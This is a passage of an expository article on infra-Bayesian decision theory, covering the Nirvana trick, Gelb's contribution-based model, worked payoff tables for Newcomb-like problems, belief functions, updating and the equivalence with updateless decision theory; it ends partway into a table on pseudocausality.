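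Randomising would also violate the condition. If the agent could toss a private coin to decide whether to one-box or two-box, it would have a 50% chance of acting against the written-in policy in either copy, and Murphy would have no safe choice. The agent would value the coin toss infinitely and always choose it. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies.

This restriction is milder than it sounds, because the agent can still use random devices in the environment. In Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, "buy the coin and go where it sends you" is a deterministic policy, so it can be written into a copy. Kosoy and Appel argue that this treatment of randomness is more realistic because it doesn't assume the agent has a source of random numbers that nothing else can read or tamper with. The hypothesis can include a biased coin, or a predictor who knows how the coin will land.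 *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) allows randomising in another way, by letting the agent's set of a-measures depend directly on its policy.

### Is the trick arbitrary?

For a single table, the Nirvana trick is a roundabout way of getting the desired answer. It gives two cells an infinite value so that Murphy will ignore them, when one could simply cross them out. The result is the same because Murphy takes the minimum of each row, and including an infinite value in a row doesn't change its minimum.

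However, crossing out cells gives each policy its own set of environments. The set for one-boxing would contain only the full box, and the set for two-boxing only the empty one. So far, Murphy has chosen from the same set whatever the agent's policy. The trick keeps the set fixed by building the prohibition into each environment, as a consequence of something the agent does. This matters more when a problem has many steps, because each environment only has to check the agent's latest action against the policy written into it.

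The payoff for a false prediction also has to be a reward if the agent judges policies by their worst case. If it were an infinite punishment, Murphy would always choose a false prediction, so every policy would be worth minus infinity and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. Punishment works if the agent judges policies by their best case, because the imagined chooser then picks what is best for the agent and so avoids false predictions. This combination also leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but best-case evaluation gives up the guarantee that made Kosoy choose the worst case.

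The objection is stronger as a reminder that the trick assumes the predictor's guess will match the agent's policy, without explaining why it should. Whoever writes the rule e builds in this match by letting the prediction depend on π. Take MacAskill's predictor, who only asks whether the agent is Scottish. If the modeller thinks the agent's policy has no effect on the answer, box B has the same chance of being full in every copy. Murphy still has to match the copy to the policy, but this no longer affects the box, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If the modeller thinks the prediction does vary with the policy, one-boxing comes out ahead, provided the predictor is accurate enough. The trick therefore shows what follows from each view of what a policy fixes, but doesn't settle the earlier dispute between those views.

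Kosoy and Appel at first regarded Nirvana as a hack that happened to work, but it later turned out to follow from a form of conditioning. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a version without the imaginary reward, in which an action that goes against the prediction is a logical contradiction and the model has no next state.

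## Treating a false prediction as a contradiction: the test problems worked out

Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the version without Nirvana. When an agent acts against a prediction in this version, the probability of that branch disappears. Kosoy and Appel now send newcomers to Gelb's series instead of their own, which they opened as Diffractor and Vanessa with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

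Gelb uses losses instead of utilities, with 0 for the best outcome in a problem and 1 for the worst. The agent wants a small expected loss, and Murphy makes it as large as he can.

### Probabilities that add up to less than one

A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. "Rain 0.3, dry 0.5" is a contribution with 0.2 missing. Gelb interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. In the *zero contribution*, every outcome has probability 0, so the contradiction has probability 1.

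A *supracontribution* is a set of contributions for Murphy to choose from. Like a credal set, it is closed and convex. It also contains the zero contribution and, along with each of its members, every contribution that gives no outcome a higher probability than that member does. These extra members don't help Murphy, since lowering a probability can never raise the expected loss. The expected loss under a supracontribution Θ is

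E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x)

An agent that conditions on an event would scale the remaining probabilities up to 1 before taking this average. Gelb's agent leaves them as they are. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, and the best outcome adds nothing either, so the agent values a contradiction exactly as highly as the best outcome. Writing utility as U = 1 − L makes this explicit:

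1 − Σ θ(x) · L(x) = Σ θ(x) · U(x) + (1 − Σ θ(x))

The right-hand side is the value of an a-measure whose constant b equals the missing probability. A contradiction therefore has the same effect as a Nirvana worth as much as the best ordinary outcome. Kosoy and Appel preferred this finite version of Nirvana in principle.

The word "fuzzy" in Gelb's title refers to membership. A distribution is either in a credal set or outside it, but it can belong to a supracontribution to a degree, which is the largest p ≤ 1 for which p times the distribution is still in the supracontribution. A commenter under Gelb's post points out that a contribution amounts to a distribution with a weight between 0 and 1, which is what Halpern and Leung use. But they minimise weighted regret, whereas Gelb's agent minimises weighted loss. Someone defends this choice in a reply, saying that regret works badly for learning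 because an agent whose actions affect its later state can't feasibly learn to keep its regret low against an adversary.

### A state that contains a prediction

Gelb defines a Newcombian problem as a loss function and a rule ν that gives the probability of each next observation, given the agent's policy and the observations so far. To get a model that doesn't take the agent's policy as an input, Gelb makes the prediction part of the state of the world. Each state records a predicted policy and the observations so far, but the agent sees only the latest observation.

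1. At the start of an episode, Murphy picks any predicted policy, or a mixture of several.
2. If the agent does what the predicted policy prescribes, the prediction stays the same and ν supplies the next observation.
3. If the agent does anything else, the model returns the zero contribution and the history stops.
4. When the episode ends, Murphy picks a new prediction for the next one.

(Gelb calls this a fuzzy supra-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of its environment.)

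To find the loss of a policy π when Murphy predicts π′, one adds up the losses of the histories in which the two policies act alike:

ℓ(π, π′) = Σ ν_π′(h) · L(h), over every history h in which π acts as π′ does

Here ν_π′(h) is the probability of h when the agent follows π′ and the predictor expects it to. Murphy picks the π′ that makes ℓ(π, π′) largest. Mixing predictions averages their losses, so a mixture can't produce a larger loss than the π′ he picks.

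If Murphy predicts correctly, π′ equals π, no probability is removed, and ℓ(π, π) is the policy's ordinary expected loss. Murphy can always predict correctly, so the agent never rates a policy as better than it is. It may rate a policy as worse than it is if some false prediction would give a higher loss than the true one. This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, because every false prediction leads directly to a contradiction. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes.

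### XOR blackmail

Gelb assigns a loss of 1 to the termites, which cost $1,000,000, so paying the blackmailer has a loss of 0.001. The chance of termites is still 1%.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts "pay" | Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

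Suppose the agent's policy is to pay, but Murphy predicts that it will refuse. With probability 99%, there are no termites, no letter comes, and the agent loses nothing. With probability 1%, there are termites and the letter comes. The agent then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this 1% disappears along with its loss.

Suppose the agent's policy is to refuse, but Murphy predicts that it will pay. The letter then comes whenever there are no termites. When it comes, the agent refuses and contradicts the prediction, so this 99% of the probability is removed. In the remaining 1%, the house has termites and no letter comes, so the agent has no opportunity to contradict the prediction. The loss is 0.01, the same as under the true prediction.

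The agent therefore refuses. Multiplying the losses by $1,000,000 gives $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, as in the earlier calculations.

In the second case, the agent would wrongly pay if it rescaled. Scaling the remaining 1% up to 100% would make termites certain, so refusing would have a worst-case loss of 1, while the worst-case loss for paying would still be 0.01099. Without rescaling, termites keep their 1% weight, so Murphy can't use a false prediction to make them look certain.

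Gelb compares policies in advance and doesn't discuss updating, but the a-measure update from earlier gives the same answer once the letter has arrived. If Murphy predicts "pay", the agent keeps a probability of 0.99 for the letter and a settled loss of 0.01 for the branch without one. If he predicts "refuse", it keeps a probability of 0.01 and a settled loss of 0. Paying then has a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, and refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.01, so the agent still refuses.

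### Counterfactual mugging

Here the best outcome is winning $10,000 and the worst is losing $100. On this scale, getting nothing has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts "pay" | Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

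In both cells with a false prediction, heads leads to a contradiction because the agent then does something Murphy didn't predict, so only tails contributes to the loss. If the agent would refuse but Murphy predicts that it will pay, the agent receives $10,000 on tails. Murphy has no reason to give the agent money, so he predicts correctly. Refusing then has a loss of 0.990, so the agent pays.

Paying is worth slightly less under the true prediction ($4,950) than under the false one ($5,000). Under the false prediction, an agent that pays has a 50% chance of getting nothing and a 50% chance of a contradiction, which counts as $10,000.

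### Transparent Newcomb, empty-box version

In this version, the predictor leaves box B empty if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 1 for $1,000. The agent has four policies, so Murphy has four predictions to choose from. In the table, "1 if empty, 2 if full" means one-boxing on an empty box and two-boxing on a full one. Each contradiction counts as a loss of 0.

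| Agent's policy | Predicts 1 if empty, 1 if full | Predicts 1 if empty, 2 if full | Predicts 2 if empty, 1 if full | Predicts 2 if empty, 2 if full | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if empty, 1 if full | 0.001 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0.001 |
| 1 if empty, 2 if full | Contradiction | 0 | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0 |
| 2 if empty, 1 if full | 0.001 | Contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
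| 2 if empty, 2 if full | Contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Box B is full under Murphy's first two predictions and empty under his last two. An agent that would two-box on seeing box B empty can't rule out the last two, because its behavior matches them. An agent that would one-box on seeing it empty contradicts both, so the box has to be full. The agent can then take both boxes, so its best policy is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full.

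In four cells of this table, the prediction is false but nothing exposes it. For example, the predictor may predict that an agent that always two-boxes would one-box on an empty box. The agent finds a full box, takes both, and never sees the empty box that would have proved the prediction false. These false predictions do no harm here, because none leaves the agent worse off than the true prediction for the same policy. Such predictions do harm in the full-box version with a perfect predictor, where a prediction of two-boxing on a full box leaves the box empty, so an agent that would have one-boxed never gets to refute it.

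### The verdicts compared

The next table compares how agents following each theory act. The causal and evidential agents decide when they face the choice. "Best policy" means the policy with the lowest expected loss, calculated before the agent observes anything.

| Problem | Best policy | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | Two-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
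| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Transparent, empty-box version | One-box if empty, two-box if full | Always two-boxes | Undefined if empty | Follows the best policy |
| Transparent, full-box version, perfect predictor | One-box if full | Always two-boxes | Undefined if full | Indifferent if full |
| Transparent, full-box version, predictor who sometimes errs | One-box if full | Always two-boxes | Always two-boxes | One-boxes if full, given enough rounds |

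As before, the evidential verdict is undefined where a perfect predictor rules out one of the acts. With a small chance of error, the evidential agent two-boxes there too.

The infra-Bayesian agent fails only the problem in the fifth row. It expects an empty box whatever its policy is, so it has no reason to prefer any particular action for the case where the box is full. Gelb attributes the failure to the problem not meeting a condition called pseudocausality, which all the other problems in the table meet.

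The table uses the policy that is best when chosen in advance as the standard for the right choice. MacAskill and Schwarz reject that standard, and on their view an infra-Bayesian agent would be making a mistake by paying in counterfactual mugging.

### Evidential reasoning in disguise?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspects that the Nirvana trick adds nothing new, because in Newcomb's problem the agent seems to act like an evidential agent that gives no credence to worlds in which the predictor is wrong. On this view, the trick only hides the agent's beliefs about those worlds. The same suspicion applies to Gelb's contradictions.

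The reply in the comments concedes the point for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent that sees the coin land against it drops the other branch from its calculation and keeps its $100, while the infra-Bayesian agent still counts that branch and pays. The two agents also differ in XOR blackmail, where only the evidential agent pays.

This answers the objection only for an evidential agent that conditions on its act and its observations together. An agent could instead condition on its whole policy before it observes anything. If it gives every policy nonzero probability and treats its policy as independent of things like termites and coin tosses, it chooses the best policy in every row, including the fifth. The verdicts in the table therefore give no reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian agent to this one.

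The agents differ in what they have to believe about themselves. An agent that conditions on a policy must assign it a probability, and the result may depend on what the agent thinks the policy is correlated with. This is why, in the earlier rain example, an agent could seem to make rain unlikely by planning to do a handstand in wet weather.

That plan doesn't work in Gelb's model. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% whatever Murphy predicts, and that rain has a loss of 1 and dry weather a loss of 0. If the agent plans a handstand in the rain and Murphy predicts it, the total probability stays at 1 and the expected loss is 0.5, the same as for any other plan. If Murphy predicts that the agent will walk in the rain, the handstand contradicts him and the expected loss falls to 0, so he doesn't predict that.

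The agent is protected because Murphy can always choose the true prediction. Leaving the probabilities unscaled isn't enough on its own. Suppose Murphy had no predictions to choose from, and the model contained only the agent's own guess that it would do a handstand in the rain with probability 1%. Deleting the worlds that conflict with the plan to do a handstand in the rain would leave 0.5% for rain and the full 50% for dry weather. That plan would have a loss of 0.005, compared with 0.495 for walking in all weathers, so the agent would do the handstand.

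### What it adds to updateless reasoning

Another reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asks why one shouldn't combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. That would work for the problems in the table. Gelb starts from a rule ν that already gives the probabilities of the observations for every policy, so one can calculate each policy's expected loss directly and pick the policy with the lowest, which is how Gelb defines the best policy. Contradictions and Murphy add nothing to that calculation, and in the fifth row they make the answer worse. Gelb accepts that functional decision theory gets every example right and describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to it.

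The two can also disagree in a single round when a false prediction is unlikely to be exposed. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads with probability 10%, and the agent can take a certain $2,000 instead of playing. Playing with a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $8,990, so an updateless agent plays.

Murphy can predict that the agent will play and then refuse to pay. The coin has a 90% chance of landing tails, in which case the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, which has a 10% chance, the agent pays, and this contradiction of the prediction counts as $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore values playing at $1,000 and takes the $2,000 instead.

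Murphy would have avoided this prediction if the Nirvana reward had been infinite. Repetition also helps, because if the agent plays and pays every time, the probability that the false prediction goes uncontradicted falls from 90% after one round to about 35% after ten.

A learning agent can use Gelb's model as one hypothesis among many, because what happens next in the model depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Gelb argues that to keep its regret low, a learner with the right model among its hypotheses must learn to one-box in repeated Newcomb problems and to refuse to pay in repeated XOR blackmail. Functional decision theory has no comparable account of how an agent learns what depends on its algorithm. Gelb also considers it an advantage that the infra-Bayesian theory can run as code, and Aryal and colleagues have built agents that use it. Kosoy and Appel, writing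 as Diffractor and Vanessa, said that the theory naturally leads to an implementation of UDT, and they never presented it as a rival to updateless reasoning.

The reply to the reader cited realizability, the problem that an agent can't fully describe a world that contains it. Another commenter disputes this, arguing that a program can contain a compressed description of itself, so being part of the world doesn't by itself prevent an agent from representing the world. That seems right about size, but Kosoy's argument was about running time, and compression doesn't make a computation faster. If a predictor simulates the agent in full, the agent can't find out what she predicted by simulating her. In Gelb's model the agent doesn't need to find out, because it leaves the prediction to Murphy.

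The agent can also let Murphy choose other unknowns, but this makes it cautious. Suppose that in the original counterfactual mugging, the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 50% and 99.5%. An updateless agent that considers every value in this range equally likely expects to gain about $2,450 from a policy of paying, so it pays. The infra-Bayesian agent lets Murphy choose the chance of heads as well as the prediction. At 99.5%, a policy of paying loses $49.50 on average, while refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses.

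## Belief functions: from policies to sets of possible outcomes

In Gelb's model, Murphy picks a prediction and the consequences follow from it. The original theory, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2020, uses a more general format that need not involve predictions. A *belief function* directly specifies, for each policy, what the agent thinks could happen if it followed that policy.

In the version of counterfactual mugging where the agent knows only that the chance of heads, p, is between 50% and 99.5%, its belief function assigns the policy "pay" a set with one distribution for each p in that range. In each distribution, the agent loses $100 with probability p and gains $10,000 otherwise. The policy "refuse" is assigned a set of distributions in which the agent receives nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent compares the worst distribution in each set and refuses, as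 before. Neither set includes the predictor, whose accuracy is reflected only in the $10,000 being a possible outcome of "pay" and not of "refuse".

### Plans, outcomes and environments

Kosoy and Appel define belief functions for unfinished plans as well as complete ones. A *partial policy* specifies actions after some histories but not others. A *policy stub* is a partial policy that always runs out after some finite time. The *outcome set* of a partial policy contains every history at which the plan runs out and any infinite history on which it never does. In transparent Newcomb, for example, an agent might plan to look at box B and take only that box if it is full, without deciding what to do if it is empty. This stub has two outcomes, one in which the box is full and the agent takes only that box, and one in which the box is empty and the plan ends there.

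A belief function Θ maps each partial or full policy π to a nonempty set Θ(π) of a-measures over the outcomes that π can reach. For a utility function U, the value of π is E_Θ(π)(U), the worst case over the a-measures in Θ(π). The agent follows the policy with the highest value.

An ordinary environment e gives a single distribution over outcomes for each policy π, written π·e, so its belief function assigns each policy a set with one member. These distributions are also consistent with each other, so if the agent extends its plan from eight rounds to ten, the probabilities for the first eight rounds stay the same. Conversely, any assignment of one distribution to each partial policy that is consistent in this way describes an environment.

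A belief function can allow several distributions for a policy, and the distributions for different policies don't have to come from the same environment. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, paying and refusing each have only one distribution, but no single environment produces both. An environment can respond only to what the agent has done. When the coin lands tails, an agent that would have paid on heads and one that would have refused have done the same things, but the first gets $10,000 and the second gets nothing.

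In the older theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, a belief function takes an event and returns a number, whereas Θ takes a policy and returns a set. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains that Dempster–Shafer belief functions start from evidence that may support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence gives a weight of 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "black or yellow". The degree of belief in an event is the total weight of the sets that lie inside it, which is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 0 for "black". These are also the lowest probabilities of those events in the urn's credal set, so the two theories overlap when the agent's policy has no effect on the possibilities.

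### Conditions on the sets

Kosoy and Appel call a belief function a *hypothesis* if it meets nine conditions. Six are versions of the conditions on infradistributions. Each Θ(π) must be closed and convex, and must include everything Nirvana-free that could be added without changing a worst case. It must also contain at least one a-measure that gives Nirvana no probability, which keeps the agent from pursuing Nirvana. A single upper limit on λ and b must hold for every policy, ignoring members that never determine a worst case.

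The sixth is normalisation, which now applies to all the sets together:

min over π of E_Θ(π)(0) = 0 and max over π of E_Θ(π)(1) = 1

Normalising each policy's set separately would distort comparisons between policies. Suppose each of two policies has a single a-measure with b = 0. The first has λ = 0.5 and leads to an outcome with utility 0.8, so it is worth 0.4. The second has λ = 1 and leads to an outcome with utility 0.6, so it is worth 0.6. Normalising each set separately would raise the first policy's λ to 1 and its value to 0.8, so the agent would choose it instead of the second.

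A prior made from several normalised hypotheses may fail this condition, because different hypotheses can reach the value 1 under different policies. The agent can fix this by applying the same shift and scaling to every set.

### Short plans and long ones

Two more conditions connect the agent's beliefs about short plans with its beliefs about long ones. The more important one, *consistency*, has two parts.

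- For a partial policy π, take every complete policy that extends π and cut the members of its set short at the point where π runs out. Θ(π) contains the results, their mixtures and their limits, and nothing else.
- An a-measure belongs to Θ(π) if, however early one cuts it short, the result belongs to the set for the matching stub.

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor illustrates the first half. Box B is full under every complete policy that one-boxes on seeing a full box, and empty under every other. The stub "look at the box" leaves the choice open, so its set contains a certainly full box, a certainly empty box, and every mixture of the two. An agent that hasn't decided what to do on seeing a full box thus treats the box's contents as completely open. Adding "take one box if it is full" to the plan removes the empty box from the set. This expresses Soares's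 idea that a choice rules out outcomes as a relation between sets.

The second half adds possibilities that no finite amount of experience could exclude. Together, the two halves mean that the sets for stubs determine the sets for complete policies and vice versa, so a modeller has to specify only one kind.

The other linking condition, the *extreme point condition*, matters only for hypotheses that include Nirvana. For example, an environment might be free of Nirvana for 100 rounds and then lead there whatever the agent does. Murphy would never use it against a complete policy, but it looks usable against a 50-round stub. The condition requires any worst case for a stub to be available also from something that never leads to Nirvana. The agent can then delete everything that involves Nirvana and still have a consistent hypothesis.

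### Continuity

The last condition limits how much the distant future of a plan can affect the present. Kosoy and Appel measure the distance between two policies as γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 and t is the first time at which the policies differ. Policies that differ only in the far future are therefore close together. The condition requires close policies to have close sets. If the agent changes its plan very late, then for each Nirvana-free possibility it allowed before, there must be a similar one that it allows now. (The comparison leaves out members so large that they never matter to a worst case.)

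Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent will one-box in each of the next 100 rounds. This problem meets the condition because changing the agent's plan for round 1,000,000 affects nothing before about round 999,900.

The condition excludes a predictor who fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever. With such a predictor, an agent that plans to two-box once, in round 1,000,000, finds an empty box in round 1. The box is still empty if the agent plans to two-box in round 1,000,000,000 instead, so policies arbitrarily close to "always one-box" still lead to a different outcome in round 1.

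Kosoy and Appel regard this restriction as natural, since it only requires influences from the very distant future to be weak. A predictor may look a billion rounds ahead, or even at the whole policy if the effect of later rounds fades. But the excluded problem is easy to state and has an obvious answer, which is to always one-box. An agent that does so gets $1,000,000 per round, and every other agent gets at most $1,000. Updateless decision theory handles this problem without difficulty, so the condition rules out some problems that didn't need to be excluded.

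Instead of checking all nine conditions, a modeller can list some Nirvana-free a-measures for each complete policy and verify only that no list is empty, that λ and b have a common bound, that the lists vary continuously with the policy, and that normalisation is possible. She then gets a hypothesis by taking mixtures and limits, adding whatever doesn't change the worst cases, and extending the result to partial policies. This construction shifts and rescales every policy's value by the same amounts, so the agent's choice stays the same.

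### Causality: when the beliefs come from environments

A further condition, *causality*, is optional. *proofs theorem 5*, from a later version of the theory with only five basic conditions, also treats causality separately.

To state it, choose one a-measure for each partial and full policy, in such a way that the choices fit together whenever one policy extends another. Kosoy and Appel call this an *outcome function*. It says what would happen whatever the agent did, so it amounts to an environment with a weight λ and a constant b attached. A belief function is causal if every one of its a-measures belongs to some outcome function that never leaves the belief function's sets. In symbols, for every π and every M in Θ(π), there is an outcome function *of* such that

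of(π) = M, and of(π′) is in Θ(π′) for every π′

If this holds, and the sets are nonempty, closed and convex, then there is a nonempty, closed, convex set of weighted environments that reproduces Θ exactly. The members of Θ(π) are the results of letting π interact with each environment in the set. The agent's beliefs are then equivalent to believing that it is in one of these environments and that Murphy chooses which.

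The simple belief function for counterfactual mugging with a fair coin fails this test. If an environment pays $10,000 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads, it must pay the same to an agent that would have refused. But Θ(refuse) contains no distribution in which the agent gets $10,000. Adding Nirvana as a possible outcome puts the missing distributions in Θ(refuse).

| Environment | Member of Θ(pay) | Member of Θ(refuse) |
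|---|---|---|
| "Pay" written in | Heads: −$100, tails: $10,000 | Heads: Nirvana, tails: $10,000 |
| "Refuse" written in | Heads: Nirvana, tails: $0 | Heads: $0, tails: $0 |

Each row is now an ordinary environment, and each column lists what the agent allows under one policy. Murphy avoids the two cells with Nirvana, so paying is still worth $4,950 and refusing is still worth $0. With ordinary probabilities, this repair works only for hypotheses that meet a weaker condition, pseudocausality.

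Kosoy and Appel use "causal" in a weaker sense than causal decision theory does. Their environments relate actions to later observations. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the money after acting, so an ordinary environment can return $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing without specifying when the predictor filled the box. The problem is therefore causal in their sense even without Nirvana.

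### Updating on a history

Suppose the agent has reached a history h. Let ρ be its plan for every situation that doesn't follow h, and let σ be a possible plan for what to do from now on. Joining them gives a complete policy ρσ. To evaluate σ, the agent discards any a-measure in Θ(ρσ) that has Nirvana outside h and updates the rest as it did in Ellsberg's urn, so that the utility it expected outside h goes into b. It then normalises the result by subtracting a constant W from every b and dividing every λ and every b by a factor P. Both are the same for every σ, and Kosoy and Appel define them as follows:

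W = the worst-case value of ρ if everything after h counts as 0

P = (the highest value of ρσ, over all σ, if everything after h counts as 1) − W

The agent can't leave ρ out, because b includes the utility it would have got elsewhere, which depends on what it would have done there. In the urn example, the agent's bet after learning that the ball wasn't yellow depended on whether yellow would have paid. Suppose yellow pays only if the agent claims the prize. The agent should then bet on black if it had planned to claim it, and on red if it hadn't.

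With a predictor, the value of the excluded branch can also depend on σ. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, suppose the coin has landed heads. Before normalisation, if σ is to pay, the agent's 0.5 probability of losing $100 contributes −$50 and b is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, for a total of $4,950. If σ is to refuse, both parts are zero. In the urn, b was a payoff that the agent's next choice could no longer affect. Here the agent pays because its choice also determines b, even though b stands for a branch that the coin has already ruled out.

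The factor P takes the place of the probability of h in Bayes' rule. It equals that probability when there is a single ordinary environment, but in general it is better thought of as a scaling factor. For example, if losing $100 has utility 0 and gaining $10,000 has utility 1, getting nothing has a utility of about 0.0099. W is half of this, about 0.005. If everything after heads is counted as 1, the highest value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which the agent reaches by paying. P is the difference between this value and W, about 0.995, even though the coin is fair.

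The update otherwise behaves much like conditioning. Updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once. If the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it can update each one separately and multiply that hypothesis's prior weight by its P. A hypothesis with a P of zero drops out. The agent loses nothing by ignoring it, because under that hypothesis nothing the agent does after h makes any difference.

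### An optimal policy exists

For any hypothesis and any continuous utility function U, some policy achieves

max over π of E_Θ(π)(U)

The proof has two parts. First, the value of a policy changes continuously with the policy, largely because of the continuity condition. Second, the space of policies is compact because the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step. Any infinite sequence of policies therefore contains a subsequence whose members agree with one policy for more and more steps. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so some policy has the highest possible value.

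Without continuity, there might be no best policy. Suppose a predictor fills box B in every round if the agent will one-box at least once, and leaves it empty in every round otherwise. The agent wants to one-box exactly once, which costs it $1,000 in that round. If it discounts the future, it does better to one-box in round 11 than in round 10, and better still in round 12. But if it never one-boxes, box B is always empty. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy.

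### Later selves agree with the plan

Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5 establishes dynamic consistency. (*proofs section 2 3 updates decision theory*, which contains the proofs, numbers this and the next theorem one higher.) Write Θ|h for the updated hypothesis, and let σ and σ′ be two plans for what to do after h. Then

if E_Θ|h(σ)(U) > E_Θ|h(σ′)(U), then E_Θ(ρσ)(U) > E_Θ(ρσ′)(U)

and the same holds with "<" or "=" in both places. If the agent prefers σ to σ′ after reaching h, it would also have preferred σ in advance, provided that ρ is the same. This follows from the identity

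E_Θ(ρσ)(U) = W + P · E_Θ|h(σ)(U)

W and P don't depend on σ, so when P is positive, both sides rank the plans in the same order. When P is zero, the update is undefined, but every plan for h then has the same value in advance.

In counterfactual mugging, the updated value of paying is about 0.4975. The identity gives 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.4975 = 0.5, which is the value of paying before the toss.

The theorem guarantees that an agent will later agree with its plan, but not that the plan is good. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 whether it lands heads or tails. If the agent would pay either way, she gives it $10,000 in return. Paying either way is worth $9,900, refusing either way is worth $0, and paying on only one side is worth −$50. An agent that plans to refuse either way and then sees heads compares −$50 for paying with $0 for refusing, so it sticks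 to its plan and misses the $9,900. The agent avoids this only if it chooses the whole policy at once.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows everything it would have done in situations that never arose. Kosoy and Appel use this requirement only to define an ideal standard, and say that real agents don't meet it. The theorem also wouldn't persuade MacAskill or Schwarz, because the agreement depends on counting the excluded branches.

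### Equivalence with updateless decision theory

Theorem 6 concerns environments that may depend on the agent's policy, like the rule e(π, h, a) in the Nirvana trick. The dependence must be continuous, but the predictor need not be accurate, and an environment that ignores the policy also qualifies. Let S be a set of such environments. For each policy π, put the distributions π·e for all e in S into one set, each with λ = 1 and b = 0, and complete the result into a hypothesis Θ. Then for every utility function U, the same policies achieve

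max over π of min over e in S of E(U; π, e)

and

max over π of E_Θ(π)(U)

(If S is infinite, a greatest lower bound may have to replace the minimum.) The first expression is updateless decision theory with a worst case over S. If S contains only one environment, the agent chooses in advance the policy with the highest expected utility, as in ordinary updateless decision theory.

This holds because the sets contain exactly the distributions over which the updateless agent takes its minimum, and completing them shifts and scales all values equally. Most of the proof is checking that the completion is possible. None of the sets is empty, and λ and b are the same throughout. Normalisation works because a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1 and a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0. Continuity requires the environments in S to share a limit on how strongly late changes of policy affect the present. A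 finite S always has such a limit, but an infinite set of predictors might not if the first looks one round ahead, the second two, and so on.

Belief functions avoid the errors that false predictions caused in Gelb's model, because their sets contain no false predictions for Murphy to choose. In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, Gelb's agent was indifferent about what to do on seeing a full box. A belief function can assign $1,000,000 to the policies that one-box on a full box, so an agent using it follows one of them. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands heads only 10% of the time and $2,000 is available instead of playing, an agent with a belief function correctly values playing at $8,990.

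The format also covers cases in which the agent's existence depends on its policy, such as Schwarz's example of an agent whose father may have reasoned as it does. *proofs section 2 3 updates decision theory* suggests adding an initial event that either starts the history or ends it with a fixed utility for not existing. The probability that the history starts may depend on the policy, as long as it does so continuously.

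Theorem 6 is close to true by construction, though, because whoever writes the belief function has already decided what would happen under each policy. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their treatment of the standard problems is in a sense cheating, because it assumes that the agent already has the correct hypothesis. The five-and-ten problem, for instance, disappears because the belief function assigns $10 to taking the $10 bill whether or not the agent takes it, so no proof about the agent's own behaviour can interfere. Kosoy and Appel are much more interested in whether an agent could learn such a hypothesis by facing the same problem repeatedly.

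The theory also doesn't yet cover the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver wants to take the second of two exits but, on reaching an exit, can't remember whether they have already passed one. In this theory, a policy assigns an action to each history, so it could assign going straight on at the first exit and turning off at the second. The driver can't follow that policy because they don't know which history they are in.

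## Pseudocausality: when a false prediction can be exposed

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A belief function gets this problem right only because its author has already left out the false predictions. If Murphy picks the prediction instead, he needs a reason to avoid the false ones, but when the predictor never errs, he can choose one without penalty.

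The table shows each policy's payoff under each prediction. If the predictor fills the box, her prediction for an empty box makes no difference, so the first column of predictions covers two cases.

| Agent's policy | Predicts one-boxing if full | Predicts two-boxing if full, one-boxing if empty | Predicts two-boxing either way | Worst case | Under a true prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
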